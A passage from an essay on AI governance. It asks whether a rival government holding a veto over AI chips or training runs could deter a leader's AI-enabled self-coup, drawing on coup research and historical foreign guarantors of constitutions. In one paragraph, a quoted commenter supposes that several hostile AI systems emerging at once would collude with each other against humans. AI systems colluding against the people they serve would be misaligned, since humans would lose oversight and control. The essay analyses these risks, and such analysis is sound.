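James Fearon, who doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear state, also gave the standard account of why such bargains fail. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both the losses of war. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger may promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will hold it to the promise once it is strong. Its rival, knowing this, may prefer to fight while it still can.

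This problem is especially severe in a deal over a training run, because the rival would be approving the model that could let the ruler ignore the rival afterwards. Beijing might approve the run in return for a promise about Taiwan, for example. But if the new model gave the president decisive power over his own country and a large lead over China, he would gain little by honouring the promise. Yeltsin, by contrast, still needed Western money after October 1993. He also still needed generals, and he settled the assault on the parliament with his defence minister.

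The rival could ask the president to deliver his side of the deal in advance. Chips and model files suit this because he cannot easily get them back. But he can hand over less in advance than he could promise for later, and a large early transfer might expose the plot.

There is a stronger reply to the commitment problem. If the ruler's data centres go on needing a code from Beijing, he cannot safely break his word, and the veto makes his promise enforceable. How far this works depends on how long he would take to replace the chips. Let *v* be what the locked chips are worth to him each year, *b* what keeping his promise costs him each year, and *n* the number of years he would need to replace them. Let δ be the weight he gives to next year compared with this one. Breaking the promise saves him *b* every year but costs him *v* for *n* years, so he keeps it only if

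b < v(1 − δⁿ)

Suppose the chips are worth $100 billion a year to him and δ is 0.9. If he needs five years to replace them, Beijing can hold him to a promise that costs him up to about $41 billion a year. The limit falls to $10 billion if he needs one year, and to about $5 billion if he needs six months. A ruler with very capable AI and a whole country's industry might replace the chips quickly. Any reserve of chips that need no code, such as the one each country would keep under Plan A, would also reduce *v*.

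A broad veto that covers inference as well as training is better at stopping a plot, but it is also better at enforcing a corrupt deal with the plotter. It gives Beijing continuing leverage over a ruler whose AI workforce runs on the licensed chips. A veto on frontier training runs alone gives Beijing much less leverage once he has the model he needs.

Even a limited hold over the ruler might change Beijing's decision. In the self-coup case calculated earlier, the rival refused the run when it thought the ruler had a 30% chance of keeping a promise worth 50. It would have consented if that chance had been above about 53%, or if the chance had stayed at 30% but the promise had been worth more than 88.

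Chips could also enforce some promises directly. A ruler could use the processor that Aarne and Petrie describe to commit his data centres to a limit on further training, which might matter a lot to a rival that fears being left behind. He could not use it to prove that he would stay out of a war over Taiwan, so for that promise Beijing would have to rely on the threat to withhold the next code.

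The ruler also has reason to distrust Beijing, which could take his payment and then refuse to authorise the run, or demand more each time the licence came up for renewal. If he expects this, he will rush to build chips that don't need the code, and the bargain will last only until he succeeds. Beijing might accept it anyway, as Germany accepted a short-lived bargain with Lenin.

### When both governments gain and the public pays

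Governments could also use the veto system against their own citizens, even without a plotter. In the comments on the critique *AI 2040*, a reader called Thane argues that for every plan to spread power, there is an otherwise identical plan that leaves the power with whoever carries it out. He thinks those in charge would always find it rational to choose the second plan. He expects governments and companies to reach an agreement among themselves and leave everyone else with nothing. He expects the same of hostile AI systems if several emerged at once, contrary to the hope that some of them would side with humans.

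Thane uses privacy as an example. Plan A includes "zero data retention", under which AI companies would not store some of their customers' conversations. Thane asks why China would agree to Plan A with this protection when it could propose the same deal without it. According to the critique, the protection is already thin. Worldwide, the plan would allow computing power equal to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to run with full privacy, 100 million with partial privacy, and 100 billion with none. If all three limits were reached, about 0.1% of the capacity would have any privacy protection.

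The critic notes that the plan has elaborate measures to stop a country from leaving the deal but none to make either government respect its citizens' privacy, so he expects privacy to be dropped. Each government would enforce the chip limits because it fears the other's chips, but neither has a similar reason to protect the other's citizens. A US president who wanted to read his opponents' conversations could get Beijing to agree by letting it do the same.

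One of Plan A's authors replied that power can be concentrated to different degrees, and that a group of governments, some of them still real democracies, would be far better than a single dictator ruling the world. He expects the plan's transparency to help preserve those democracies by making it harder for leaders to seize power with AI. He agreed that very capable AI tends to concentrate power and said it would be very hard to resist. The critic doubted that democracies other than the United States would have much influence in the group, because China would object to being outvoted.

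Ryan Greenblatt, who also co-wrote the plan, is more optimistic about incomplete versions of it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes him as saying that they would still be good and that verification and very strong transparency are the core. Those parts would probably survive a corrupt bargain better than privacy would, since each government needs to see how the other trains its models. But Beijing only needs Chinese inspectors to see American training records, and it would lose nothing if a president stopped showing them to American voters.

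## How outside powers have responded to coups and self-coups

Lenin's train, the Moscow coup of 1991 and Yeltsin's assault on the parliament are only three cases, and three others might suggest a different conclusion. Political scientists have much larger datasets. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026, including 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts. Researchers have used such data to study which coups foreign governments object to and whether their objections make any difference.

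### Would anyone come to the rescue?

In April 2025, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, raised the possibility with Tom Davidson of Forethought that other countries might intervene if a small group used AI to seize power in the United States. They would still be independent, and both allies and adversaries might be alarmed enough to act. Davidson called this "one of the less convincing objections" to his scenario. Even when soldiers take over a very weak country without nuclear weapons, he said, other governments protest and impose sanctions but can rarely force them out.

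Wiblin replied that AI might make the new regime permanent, which would give governments that foresaw this a stronger reason to intervene at once rather than wait for it to fall. He added that they would care far more about a takeover in Washington than about one in Equatorial Guinea. Davidson doubted that permanence would matter much, because he thinks most people respond to a coup by worrying about the next decade or so. He accepted that other countries would be keener to prevent a power grab in the United States, but said that American military and economic power would also make one much harder to stop.

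Wiblin then said that many countries would like to change the government of a nuclear power but regard it as hopeless because they fear nuclear retaliation, at least after the plotters control the nuclear chain of command. Davidson agreed.

Davidson's rule has exceptions. American troops restored Haiti's elected president in 1994, three years after a coup. In 2017 West African troops entered the Gambia and forced out Yahya Jammeh, who had lost an election and refused to leave. But both countries were far smaller than the states that intervened.

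### Which coups draw a reaction

In *The International Community's Reaction to Coups*, Shannon, Thyne and colleagues counted the signals that states and international organisations sent after coups between 1950 and 2011. They wanted to know whether governments react to defend principles such as democracy or to protect their material interests.

Coups drew more reactions when they targeted democracies or happened in wealthy countries, but not when they happened in countries with a lot of oil or trade. Shannon concludes that principles seem to matter more than material interests.

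By this measure, a coup in the United States would attract as much attention as any in history, which supports Wiblin on motive. But the study counts government statements, which require little sacrifice. Most Western states condemned the Egyptian army's overthrow of an elected president in 2013, yet, as Thyne and Hitch (2020) recount in *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups*, the United States avoided the word "coup" and continued its aid. Material interests might have little effect on what a government says but still determine what it is willing to give up.

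### What pressure achieves after a coup

Thyne, Powell and colleagues (2018), in *Even Generals Need Friends*, compared how long coup leaders stayed in power with the reactions they met at home and abroad. They expected hostile reactions to shorten a leader's time in office, and found that foreign responses had a "profound influence", especially when they came from strong states or organisations. They also found tentative evidence that individual states had the most effect during the Cold War and international organisations did afterwards.

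Part of this pattern may be reverse causation. Governments risk little by condemning a junta that already looks weak and have good reason to be polite to one that looks secure, so some of the leaders who met hostility might have lost power anyway.

The most detailed numbers come from Goemans and Marinov's *Electoral Reversals* (2011), a working paper whose published version appeared in 2014. They examined every change of leader in 164 countries and identified 233 successful coups between 1960 and 2004. They then measured how long each country took to hold a competitive election, meaning one in which opposition parties could run and the leader's own office was at stake.

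| Period | Coups in the comparison | Share with a competitive election within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1990 | 167 | 25% |
| 1991–2004 | 43 | 74% |

Goemans and Marinov attribute much of the change to Western aid. During the Cold War, Western governments often overlooked coups by friendly generals. From the 1990s the European Union, and later the United States, threatened to withhold aid unless coup leaders held early elections. As Goemans explained in *A coup for democracy?* (2014), the threat worked because Soviet aid had disappeared and juntas had no other source of support.

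If this is right, aid should have made no difference to post-coup elections before 1991 and a large difference afterwards, and that is what they found. After 1991, a country that depended heavily on Western aid had a 30% chance of holding a competitive election in any given year after a coup, against 12% for a country that hardly depended on it. If those chances stayed the same for five years, the chance of at least one competitive election in that time would be about 83% and 47%. The true gap is probably a bit smaller, because the low-aid country in this comparison is two standard deviations below the average, which in their data would mean a negative amount of aid.

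Western donors also became more willing to use their leverage. On average, aid did not change after coups before 1991, but it fell by 20% after later coups.

These figures make Davidson's claim look too strong for poor countries. After the Cold War, the coup's leader was out of power following 76% of post-coup elections. Since 74% of coups led to elections, this suggests that a little over half of coups ended with the leader gone after a vote, though the 76% comes from only 29 elections. The elections did not necessarily restore the ousted government, and domestic pressure must account for some of them.

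A country can also hold elections after a coup without becoming a democracy. Derpanopoulos, Frantz and colleagues found in *Are coups good for democracy?* that coups in dictatorships sometimes led to democracy but more often to a new dictatorship, and that repression of citizens tended to increase.

Foreign condemnation may even make authoritarian rule more likely after a coup. Thyne and Hitch argue that a coup leader whom foreign democracies support has a reason to hold elections, to keep their support and gain legitimacy at home, while a leader they condemn turns to authoritarian methods to survive. Their tests support a link between foreign reactions and the later level of democracy. So hostility might shorten a usurper's rule but make it more repressive while it lasts.

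Coup leaders also try to win acceptance by offering something in return. *Staying Compliant or Staying in Office?* (Flinchum 2022) found that regimes that took power in coups contribute more troops to peacekeeping than other regimes do, and that those that met foreign criticism contribute the most. Some may want their soldiers far from the capital, but the pattern also fits the bargains described in the previous section.

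### How pressure can prevent a coup it cannot stop

Goemans and Marinov use a small model to explain how pressure that arrives after a coup can discourage plotters beforehand. A plotter's coup succeeds with probability α. If it does, he can try to rule without an election, which works with probability β, or he can call an election. Let ruling be worth 1 to him, failure 0, the policies of an elected government *m*, and the present situation *s*. He tries to keep power if β is greater than *m*, and he attempts the coup in the first place only if

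α × max(β, m) > s

Suppose α is 0.5, *m* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.3 (invented values). If a potential coup leader has an 80% chance of holding on without an election, the coup is worth 0.4 to him, so he goes ahead. Now suppose foreign donors will cut off the money he needs for his troops, which lowers his chance of holding on from 80% to 40%. He would then do better to call an election after taking power, so the coup is worth only 0.25 to him and he doesn't attempt it.

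In this account, outsiders affect β but have little effect on α. Goemans and Marinov think that a coup usually happens too quickly for outsiders to stop, and that foreign armies avoid local power struggles even when stationed in the country. They cite a survey of French interventions in Africa that found only three attempts after 1990 to influence a coup in progress.

Regional organisations have adopted the same approach. *From military putsch to civilian government*, from the German development research institute IDOS, points to legally binding rules against juntas in the African Union and in ECOWAS, the West African bloc. *Combating Coups D'État In Africa, 1950–2014* (Powell, Lasley and Schiel, 2016) found that the African Union had contributed to a decline in coups in Africa, even in countries where it should have had little leverage. The paper estimated that the African Union's effect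 was larger than that of the end of the Cold War.

Coups returned to Africa in the early 2020s. The researcher Ernest Harsch describes them as an unexpected string and attributes them partly to the weakness of Africa's own democracies, in an article announced in Columbia IAS's *New Publication* (2025). When soldiers seized power in Niger in 2023, ECOWAS threatened to invade but did not. The region's juntas could also turn to Russia, whereas coup leaders in the 1990s had lacked an alternative patron.

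### Do outsiders go easier on self-coups?

These studies provide little evidence about self-coups, the kind of seizure that matters most for the United States. Powell and Thyne excluded self-coups from their coup data, and Goemans and Marinov looked for transfers of power from one leader to another, which a self-coup does not involve.

In *Power Grabs from the Top* (2024), Arthur Goldsmith verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. In *Incumbent takeovers* (2023), Baturo and Tolstrup prefer a broader category that includes slow expansions of power and covers dictatorships as well as democracies. A leader might close parliament or evade a term limit, and over the years his country may change from one type of regime to another, as Venezuela did under Hugo Chávez.

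There are no figures for self-coups comparable to the 25% and 74%, so the evidence that outsiders treat them more gently is indirect. Some of it comes from how governments wrote the rules. According to Tansey's *The Fading of the Anti-Coup Norm*, the standards that emerged after the early 1990s require outsiders to help return ousted leaders to power and to exclude coup leaders from future politics. A self-coup has no ousted leader to return, and its leader is the president, with whom foreign governments already deal. IDOS describes the usual first demand as a transfer of power to a civilian government, but a president who has just closed his parliament may well be a civilian already. The American law that suspends aid has the same gap, since it applies when a military coup or decree removes an elected head of government.

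*Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu 2024) found that leaders who extend their rule this way stay in power longer than leaders installed by coups. Light foreign punishment could be one reason, but a simpler explanation is that a sitting president already controls the ministries, the police and the budget, while a new coup leader must still gain control of them.

President Alberto Fujimori of Peru closed Congress and suspended the constitution in April 1992 with the army's support. The United States and other donors suspended much of their aid, and the Organization of American States pressed him to restore democratic government. The pressure led him to hold an election for a new congress that November, as in the post-Cold War pattern, but his supporters won a majority and wrote a constitution that let him run again. He ruled until 2000.

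In Tunisia, President Kais Saied suspended parliament in July 2021, then ruled by decree and introduced a new constitution that gave him much more power. Western governments expressed concern. In 2023 the European Union signed an agreement with him that included more than €100 million to control migration.

South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. Less than three hours later, legislators who had pushed past soldiers into the National Assembly voted to lift it. The United States, which has some 28,500 troops in the country, said it had received no warning. Koreans stopped the self-coup before foreign governments had time to influence the outcome.

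In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that mature democracies look less robust against executive takeovers than against military coups, and he cites Hungary as a recent example of a country that has become more autocratic. That leaves the United States most exposed to executive takeover, which foreign governments have the most trouble recognising and the fewest rules for punishing.

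### What changes if the outsider holds a key

Most of the obstacles that Davidson and Wiblin discuss apply to intervening by force or punishing an existing regime. A rival could use its veto before the seizure of power, and would not need soldiers to do so.

| Response | Cost to the outsider | When it takes effect | What the usurper loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condemnation | Very low | Within hours | Some legitimacy |
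| Suspended aid | Low | Over months | Money, if he depends on it |
| Invasion | Prohibitive against a nuclear power | Usually after the seizure | His office |
| Refused training run | Low, unless the refusal wrecks the agreement | Before the seizure, if he still needs the model | A stronger AI model |

In the terms of Goemans and Marinov's model, the veto would let an outsider reduce α, the plotter's chance of seizing power, which foreign governments have rarely managed to do. Reducing α matters because cutting off aid would do little to a ruler with an AI workforce, so β might be close to 1. With the earlier values for α and *s*, the coup would then be worth 0.5 to the plotter, and an outsider could deter him only by bringing his chance of success below 30%. To be deterred, he would have to believe there was at least a 40% chance that the rival would refuse and that the refusal would stop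 him.

Nuclear weapons are also less of an obstacle when the dispute is over a licence. Wiblin argued that outsiders hesitate once the plotters control nuclear weapons, and in a self-coup the president controls them lawfully from the start. But he could hardly threaten war over a licence without drawing attention to why he needed it so badly. Destroying his data centres, the threat Plan A relies on, would bring back the nuclear danger.

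The rival may still not act, even if acting carries less risk. Donors also risk little by suspending aid, yet aid fell by only a fifth on average after coups since 1991. Donors who hesitated usually did so because they wanted something from the new ruler, such as Saied's help with migration, not because they feared him. The Chinese government would want much more from a US president.

Governments are slow to decide that a coup has happened, because calling it a coup commits them to act. So far this has helped usurpers, since ordinary relations continue while governments deliberate. It would help them again if the veto relied on licences that the rival's computers renewed automatically every three months. If each large training run needed a new decision instead, undecided officials would delay the plot without accusing anyone. They would also delay honest projects, which is a good reason for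 the two governments to prefer automatic renewal.

### Donors were not rivals

Most of the states in the record are small and poor. In Goemans and Marinov's data, Western aid averaged about 9% of national income in countries that had experienced a coup. The United States receives no aid that it would miss, and no group of donors could do to it what Brussels did to Niger. Chacha and Powell note in *Economic Interdependence and Post-Coup Democratization* that hopes for democracy after coups depend on the belief that outsiders have enough leverage to coerce the new government. A veto over chips would give its holder leverage that nobody has had over a superpower before, so the weakness of past pressure is little evidence of how strong a chip veto would be.

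The outsiders' motives are harder to apply to this case. Aid worked after 1991 because the donors wanted elections, said so in advance and had no competitor for the junta's loyalty. A Chinese keyholder would also have no competitor if the plotter's chips would run only with its code. But it has no particular desire for American elections, and the proposals would not require it to announce how it would respond to a self-coup.

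The years before 1991 are a closer match for a world of two rivals. Goemans and Marinov write that each side then judged a coup by whose ally it hurt, and they found no reliable connection in that period between Western aid and later elections. In 1962, President Kennedy supported a coup in Argentina and opposed one in Peru, and joked that he had to think for a while to tell the difference. But the superpowers were responding to seizures in third countries, where the winner might become an ally or an enemy, and neither had to decide whether to let a usurper take over the other.

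## Foreign powers that guaranteed another state's constitution

A guarantor is a foreign state with a treaty right or duty to uphold another state's constitution, which the donors that cut aid to juntas did not have. It is often a neighbour or an old enemy. Guarantors are the closest historical match to a keyholder, because they too had a formal say in another country's politics. Russia was a guarantor in Sweden and Poland-Lithuania during the eighteenth century, and Britain, Greece and Turkey became guarantors in Cyprus in 1960.

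### Sweden

Sweden gave up absolute monarchy while it was losing a long war against Russia. Its constitution of 1720 moved power from the king to the riksdag, a parliament of nobles, clergy, townsmen and peasants. *After Poltava* (Munch-Petersen, 1997) describes how Russia became this constitution's protector. During the peace talks of 1721, the Russian tsar, Peter the Great, was hosting a young duke with a claim to the Swedish throne. Swedish leaders feared that Peter would use the duke to meddle in their new system. They therefore insisted on Article 7 of the Treaty of Nystad, in which Peter promised not to interfere in Sweden's domestic affairs or its form of government, and to stop others from doing so.

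For decades, Russian governments treated the promise in Article 7 to stop others as a guarantee of the 1720 constitution, which gave them a right and a duty to uphold it. When King Frederick I tried to strengthen the crown in 1723, Peter's minister in Stockholm bought votes in the riksdag, and the Russian fleet made a show of force in the Baltic. Frederick failed, though Munch-Petersen thinks the main reason was that two Swedish parties had combined against him. The fleet's appearance also turned Swedish opinion against Russia.

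Russia valued the constitution because it kept Sweden weak. Peter is supposed to have said in 1700 that he would prefer Sweden to be a republic, since people thought republics less dangerous to their neighbours. Later Russian governments recruited partners for the same policy. Marx's *Secret Diplomatic History of The Eighteenth Century* reprints a March 1765 dispatch from Sir George Macartney, the British envoy in St Petersburg. Macartney reported that Denmark had secretly agreed to follow Russia's line in Sweden, and that Nikita Panin, who ran Catherine the Great's foreign policy, did not want "the smallest change" to the Swedish constitution. Macartney had also heard that £1,500 a year from Britain would be enough to keep French influence out of Stockholm. Britain and Russia would present their Swedish clients as friends of liberty, not as a foreign faction.

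France backed Gustav III, who became king in 1771, because it wanted a strong Swedish crown as a check on Russia. Louis XV promised to support a royal takeover, resumed payment of overdue subsidies and sent an experienced diplomat to Stockholm. On 19 August 1772 Gustav won over the guards and locked up his council. The riksdag, surrounded by troops, then accepted a constitution under which it could meet only when he summoned it and discuss only what he proposed, although he still needed its consent to raise taxes or start an offensive war. The self-coup was popular, and nobody died in it.

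The coup triggered the guarantees that Russia, Prussia and Denmark had given, but none of them used force. The historian Oakley explains that Russia had not yet ended its war with the Ottoman Empire, and that both Russia and Prussia were busy dividing up Polish territory. Denmark could not act alone and accepted Gustav's assurances that he meant it no harm. According to the chapter *Gustavus Averts the Vengeance of the Neighbors* in an older history of Sweden, Catherine was furious, and her ambassador in Stockholm complained that his former friends were wearing the king's white armband and did not dare to visit him.

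Roberts (1964), in *Great Britain and the Swedish Revolution, 1772–73*, writes that the coup twice brought Europe to the edge of a general war in the following nine months. Preserving Sweden's 1720 constitution had become one of the main aims of British foreign policy. But when Russia looked for support, George III saw no reason to join its protest, since no treaty of alliance bound him to. Russia's own declaration was late, which Roberts blames on Panin's laziness.

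In a secret alliance, Catherine and Denmark called the coup an act of violence and looked forward to restoring the old constitution at the first good opportunity. Her war with the Ottomans ended in 1774, which left her free to act for 13 years, but she did nothing. Gustav even visited her in St Petersburg in 1777.

In 1788, when Russia was again fighting the Ottomans, Gustav attacked it, in breach of his own constitution. The peace of 1790 cancelled Russia's right to interfere in Swedish affairs. Peter's reported fear of a strong Swedish king had been reasonable, and Catherine's failure to stop Gustav in 1772 led to this war.

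### Poland-Lithuania

The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth was a large state with an elected king and a very weak government. Under the liberum veto, a single deputy could end a session of its parliament, the Sejm, and cancel everything the session had passed. In 1717 the Sejm limited the standing army to 24,000 men, and the state could pay for far fewer.

Poland's neighbours worked to preserve its political system. Kordel's *The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth in Eighteenth-Century Alliance Treaties of the Neighbouring Countries, 1720–72* traces the promises that Russia, Prussia and Austria made to each other about Poland. In 1720 Russia and Prussia agreed to protect the "liberties" of the Polish nobility, which mainly meant the liberum veto, the elected monarchy and the small army. They repeated the promise in later treaties, and in a secret article of 1764 they agreed to use force against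 any attempt to change the system. Russia wanted to dominate the whole country, while Prussia hoped to eventually take territory from a weak Poland.

Peter had failed to become the official guarantor of the Polish settlement of 1717, but Catherine gained a similar role half a century later. In 1764 she secured the election of Stanislaus Augustus Poniatowski as king, but he and his relatives then began to reform the state. Catherine demanded equal political rights for Protestant and Orthodox nobles, and when the Sejm refused in 1766, she sent in more troops. Kordel calls her ambassador, Prince Repnin, the actual ruler of Poland by this point. Under pressure from Repnin, the Sejm of 1767–68 declared the nobility's main privileges permanent and approved a treaty whose fourth article made Russia the guarantor of the constitution. After that, any political change needed St Petersburg's approval.

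Polish nobles rebelled against the settlement in 1768. The Ottomans sided with them and declared war on Russia that October. Catherine's army was still fighting that war when Gustav seized power in Stockholm, so imposing the guarantee on Poland had left Russia unable to enforce its guarantee in Sweden. The 1768 treaty had also promised to preserve Poland's territory, but in 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria took about a third of it.

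Poland got another chance when Russia went to war with the Ottomans in 1787 and with Sweden in 1788. Prussia turned against Russia and became Poland's ally. According to the Polish government site gov.pl, the Sejm ended the guarantee treaty. On 3 May 1791 it adopted a constitution that abolished the liberum veto and made the throne hereditary. The procedure was irregular, because its drafters called the decisive session while most deputies were still away for Easter. But the Sejm was the country's lawful legislature, and nobody had overthrown a government.

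The reformers knew that their safety depended on Russia being busy elsewhere. Anusik (2017), in *The Commonwealth of Poland towards Russia in the final stage*, writes that the Sejm's leaders saw the favourable international situation ending and suggested that the king approach Russia. Catherine had already made peace with Sweden, and she made peace with the Ottomans in January 1792. Three months later a group of Polish magnates signed an appeal in St Petersburg for Russian troops to restore the old system. A Russian official had created the document, according to *War and Downfall* by the Polish state archive AGAD. The signatories put a false date on it and proclaimed it on Polish soil on 18 May, the day Russia's envoy in Warsaw announced that the Russian army had crossed the border.

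Nearly 100,000 Russian soldiers invaded Poland, Prussia abandoned its Polish ally, and the king surrendered within about two months. Russia then fulfilled its guarantee by restoring the old constitution, which it did because that constitution kept Poland helpless. In 1793 Russia and Prussia took more Polish land, and in 1795 they and Austria divided up the rest.

### Cyprus

When Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960, about four-fifths of its people were Greek Cypriots and most of the others were Turkish Cypriots. The constitution divided power between the two communities. Britain, Greece and Turkey signed a Treaty of Guarantee, which protected the constitution and the island's independence and ruled out partition and union with another country. Under Article IV, the guarantors had to consult each other if anyone broke the treaty. If they could not agree on joint action, each could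 act alone "with the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" that the treaty had created.

Each guarantor had its own interests. Many Greek Cypriots wanted union with Greece, and some Greek governments encouraged them. Turkey wanted to protect the Turkish Cypriots and to prevent Greece from controlling an island about 70 kilometres from the Turkish coast. Britain mainly wanted to keep its two military bases, which remained British territory.

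Cyprus's constitution broke down in late 1963, when Greek and Turkish Cypriots fought over a proposal to reduce the Turkish Cypriots' powers. The Turkish Cypriots lost their share in the government. Turkey prepared to invade in June 1964, but called it off after President Lyndon Johnson warned its prime minister that NATO might not defend Turkey if an invasion led the Soviet Union to intervene.

In 1974 Greece, one of the guarantors and then a military dictatorship, organised a coup in Cyprus. Greek officers commanded the Cypriot National Guard, which on 15 July overthrew the president, Archbishop Makarios, and replaced him with Nikos Sampson, a supporter of union with Greece whom Turkish Cypriots feared. Makarios escaped with British help. On 17 July the Turkish prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, flew to London, where he proposed joint action under the treaty and asked to send troops through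 the British bases. The British government refused both requests, preferring diplomacy. A House of Commons committee later concluded that Britain had had the legal right, the moral duty and the military means to intervene.

Turkey invaded alone on 20 July. Within three days Sampson had resigned and the dictatorship in Athens was collapsing. The speaker of the Cypriot parliament, Glafkos Clerides, became acting president, as the constitution provided. That largely reversed the coup, but Turkish forces stayed, and when peace talks failed in August they attacked again and took more than a third of the island. Turkey argued that the Turkish Cypriots were still in danger and that the 1960 constitution had never protected them. More than 150,000 Greek Cypriots lost their homes. Makarios returned as president that December, but Cyprus has been divided ever since, which the treaty expressly forbade.

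Lawyers still disagree about whether Article IV permitted the first landing. Turkey interprets the word "action" as including military force. Greece and Cyprus argue that the United Nations Charter forbids this use of force, whatever the treaty allows.

### What decided whether a guarantor acted

Guarantors seem to have acted when a change of regime hurt them and they had the means to reverse it.

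| Guarantor | Did the change hurt it? | Was it free to act? | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia in Sweden, 1772 | Yes | No, it was fighting the Ottomans | Protested |
| Denmark in Sweden, 1772 | Yes | No, it was too weak to act alone | Accepted the king's assurances |
| Russia in Poland, 1791–92 | Yes | Only from January 1792 | Waited, then invaded |
| Turkey in Cyprus, 1964 | Yes | No, the United States objected | Called off an invasion |
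| Greece in Cyprus, 1974 | No, its rulers wanted the change | Yes | Organised the coup |
| Britain in Cyprus, 1974 | Only slightly | Mostly | Refused to intervene |
| Turkey in Cyprus, 1974 | Yes | Yes | Invaded |

The legality of the change made little difference to how the guarantors responded. Gustav's coup succeeded even though it was plainly unlawful. An elected parliament adopted the Polish constitution, and it still provoked an invasion. Turkey did remove a usurper, but kept fighting after his lawful successor had taken over.

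The pattern is based on three countries, and it's easy to conclude in hindsight that a guarantor that did nothing wasn't free to act. Russia's behaviour between 1774 and 1787 also fits the pattern badly. Catherine had a grievance, an army and a Danish ally, but she left Gustav's constitution alone. By then Gustav had won over his subjects, strengthened his defences and kept his French alliance, so reversing the coup would have meant a serious war. In Poland she attacked just a year after the change, when the new government had hardly begun to build an army. A guarantor that misses the first chance may therefore never act.

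The best counterexample is Lesotho, where King Letsie III carried out a self-coup in August 1994, dismissing the elected government and suspending parts of the constitution. Botswana, South Africa and Zimbabwe pressed him to reverse this, and South Africa had enormous leverage because it surrounds Lesotho. The king reinstated the government within a month, without an invasion, and the three states signed the agreement as guarantors of Lesotho's democracy.

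None of the three guarantors had much to gain from Lesotho's weakness, and South Africa had held its first democratic election only four months earlier. But South Africa was about to start drawing much of Johannesburg's water from dams in Lesotho's mountains, so it had a reason to want stability there. In September 1998, protests over a disputed election and an army mutiny threatened the government. The prime minister asked for help, and South Africa and Botswana sent troops. South African soldiers fought for one of the dams, dozens of people died, and looters burned much of the capital. The government survived, but its opponents believed the guarantors had protected the winners of a stolen election.

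Soldiers overthrew Sierra Leone's elected president, Ahmad Tejan Kabbah, in 1997. A West African force led by Nigeria restored him the following year, even though Nigeria's own ruler, General Sani Abacha, was a military dictator who had taken power illegally. Abacha had other reasons to intervene, since his government was isolated abroad and wanted to be seen as the region's leading power. A guarantor evidently doesn't need to believe in democracy to restore it, and the same could be true of a foreign keyholder. But Sierra Leone under Kabbah posed no threat to Nigeria, whereas an American president might threaten China.

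### How a chip veto differs

These guarantors mostly needed soldiers, or at least a credible threat to send them. A keyholder could decline to approve a training run even while fighting a war elsewhere. In 1772, Russia couldn't spare an army to enforce its guarantee in Sweden, which would have meant fighting a second war. If its approval had been required, it could have withheld a signature with almost no effort.

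The decision would then depend much more on whether the keyholder disliked the change. With a veto, Catherine would probably have refused Gustav immediately. Greece's dictators would have approved the Cypriot coup, which they had organized. Britain might have refused the plotters in 1974, because it opposed the coup and its main objection to intervening was the burden and risk. An easy veto improves most on an army in cases like Britain's, where the guarantor cares a little about the lawful order but not enough to fight for it.

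A veto would also be quicker than sending troops, if the keyholder decided in time. Russia took a year to attack Poland. Turkey landed in Cyprus after five days, but it had been preparing for years. A keyholder would have no troops to move, but an indecisive minister could still delay it for months, as Panin delayed Russia.

However, the low effort required would also make it easier to repeat what happened in Poland. Catherine needed nearly 100,000 men, and a group of Polish nobles willing to sign an appeal that a Russian official had drawn up, to stop a reform that would have strengthened her neighbour. A keyholder that wanted to keep its rival weak could refuse a legitimate government's training runs with much less effort, and it wouldn't need to find collaborators or explain itself.

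Russia guaranteed the Swedish and Polish constitutions for reasons that a modern rival might share. A state with many internal checks is slower to act abroad, so a rival may prefer it to a state where one man decides everything. This would give the rival a selfish reason to oppose a self-coup, but also to oppose lawful reforms that made the other government more effective. The motive would be weaker if the rival thought an autocrat would be easier to bargain with or would ruin his own country.

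Guarantors, unlike a keyholder, could also take territory. Russia kept parts of Poland, and Turkey still has troops in northern Cyprus. Citizens of the protected state would be safer with a keyholder, since it could not use its veto to occupy or partition their country. But the prospect of gaining land was part of why some guarantors wanted to enforce their guarantees. A keyholder that refused a plotter would gain only his failure, so it might be less eager to act than Russia was in 1792.

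An army can also reverse a seizure of power, as Nigeria's did in Sierra Leone. A veto limited to frontier training runs cannot bring back a dismissed parliament, because the new ruler may already have the models he needs. A broader licence covering most of a country's AI chips would let the keyholder act more as South Africa did in 1994, by demanding that the elected government return before the data centres could run again. The keyholder could also use it to make other demands, as Repnin did in Warsaw.

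## China and the United States as each other's keyholder

Unlike Catherine the Great, the Chinese government claims no right to police its neighbours' constitutions, and it denies that any state has one. It wrote non-interference into a 1954 treaty with India and still treats it as a basic principle of foreign policy. Bader (2016) explains in *China's rise is not making the world more authoritarian* that in practice this means ignoring other states' domestic affairs and dealing with whatever government is in office. An official in Beijing who took the principle literally would take no position on whether an American president had seized power illegitimately.

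The United States has no such doctrine, and in 1993 it supported Yeltsin when he violated Russia's constitution. If it held a key to China's chips, it would have trouble defining an illegitimate seizure of power in a one-party state.

### How Beijing treats other countries' coups

In November 2017 Zimbabwe's army commander, General Constantino Chiwenga, visited Beijing. The next week his soldiers took control of the country and ended Robert Mugabe's 37-year rule. Beijing hoped that Zimbabwe could "properly handle its internal affairs" (The Diplomat 2017). Asked whether Chiwenga had briefed Chinese officials on his plans, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that the visit was a normal military exchange and that he was "not aware of the details" (Associated Press 2017). He also defended the trip by pointing out that Mugabe had approved it (BusinessGhana). Mugabe had been China's ally for decades,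 but by 29 November a Chinese envoy was in Harare, delivering Xi Jinping's congratulations to the new president (China's Foreign Ministry 2017).

Myanmar followed a similar course. In January 2021 China's foreign minister visited and met both Aung San Suu Kyi, the civilian leader, and Min Aung Hlaing, the army chief (China's Foreign Ministry, 2021). About three weeks later the army detained her and annulled the election her party had just won. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on February 1, 2021* records Beijing's hope that all parties would settle their differences "under the constitutional and legal framework".

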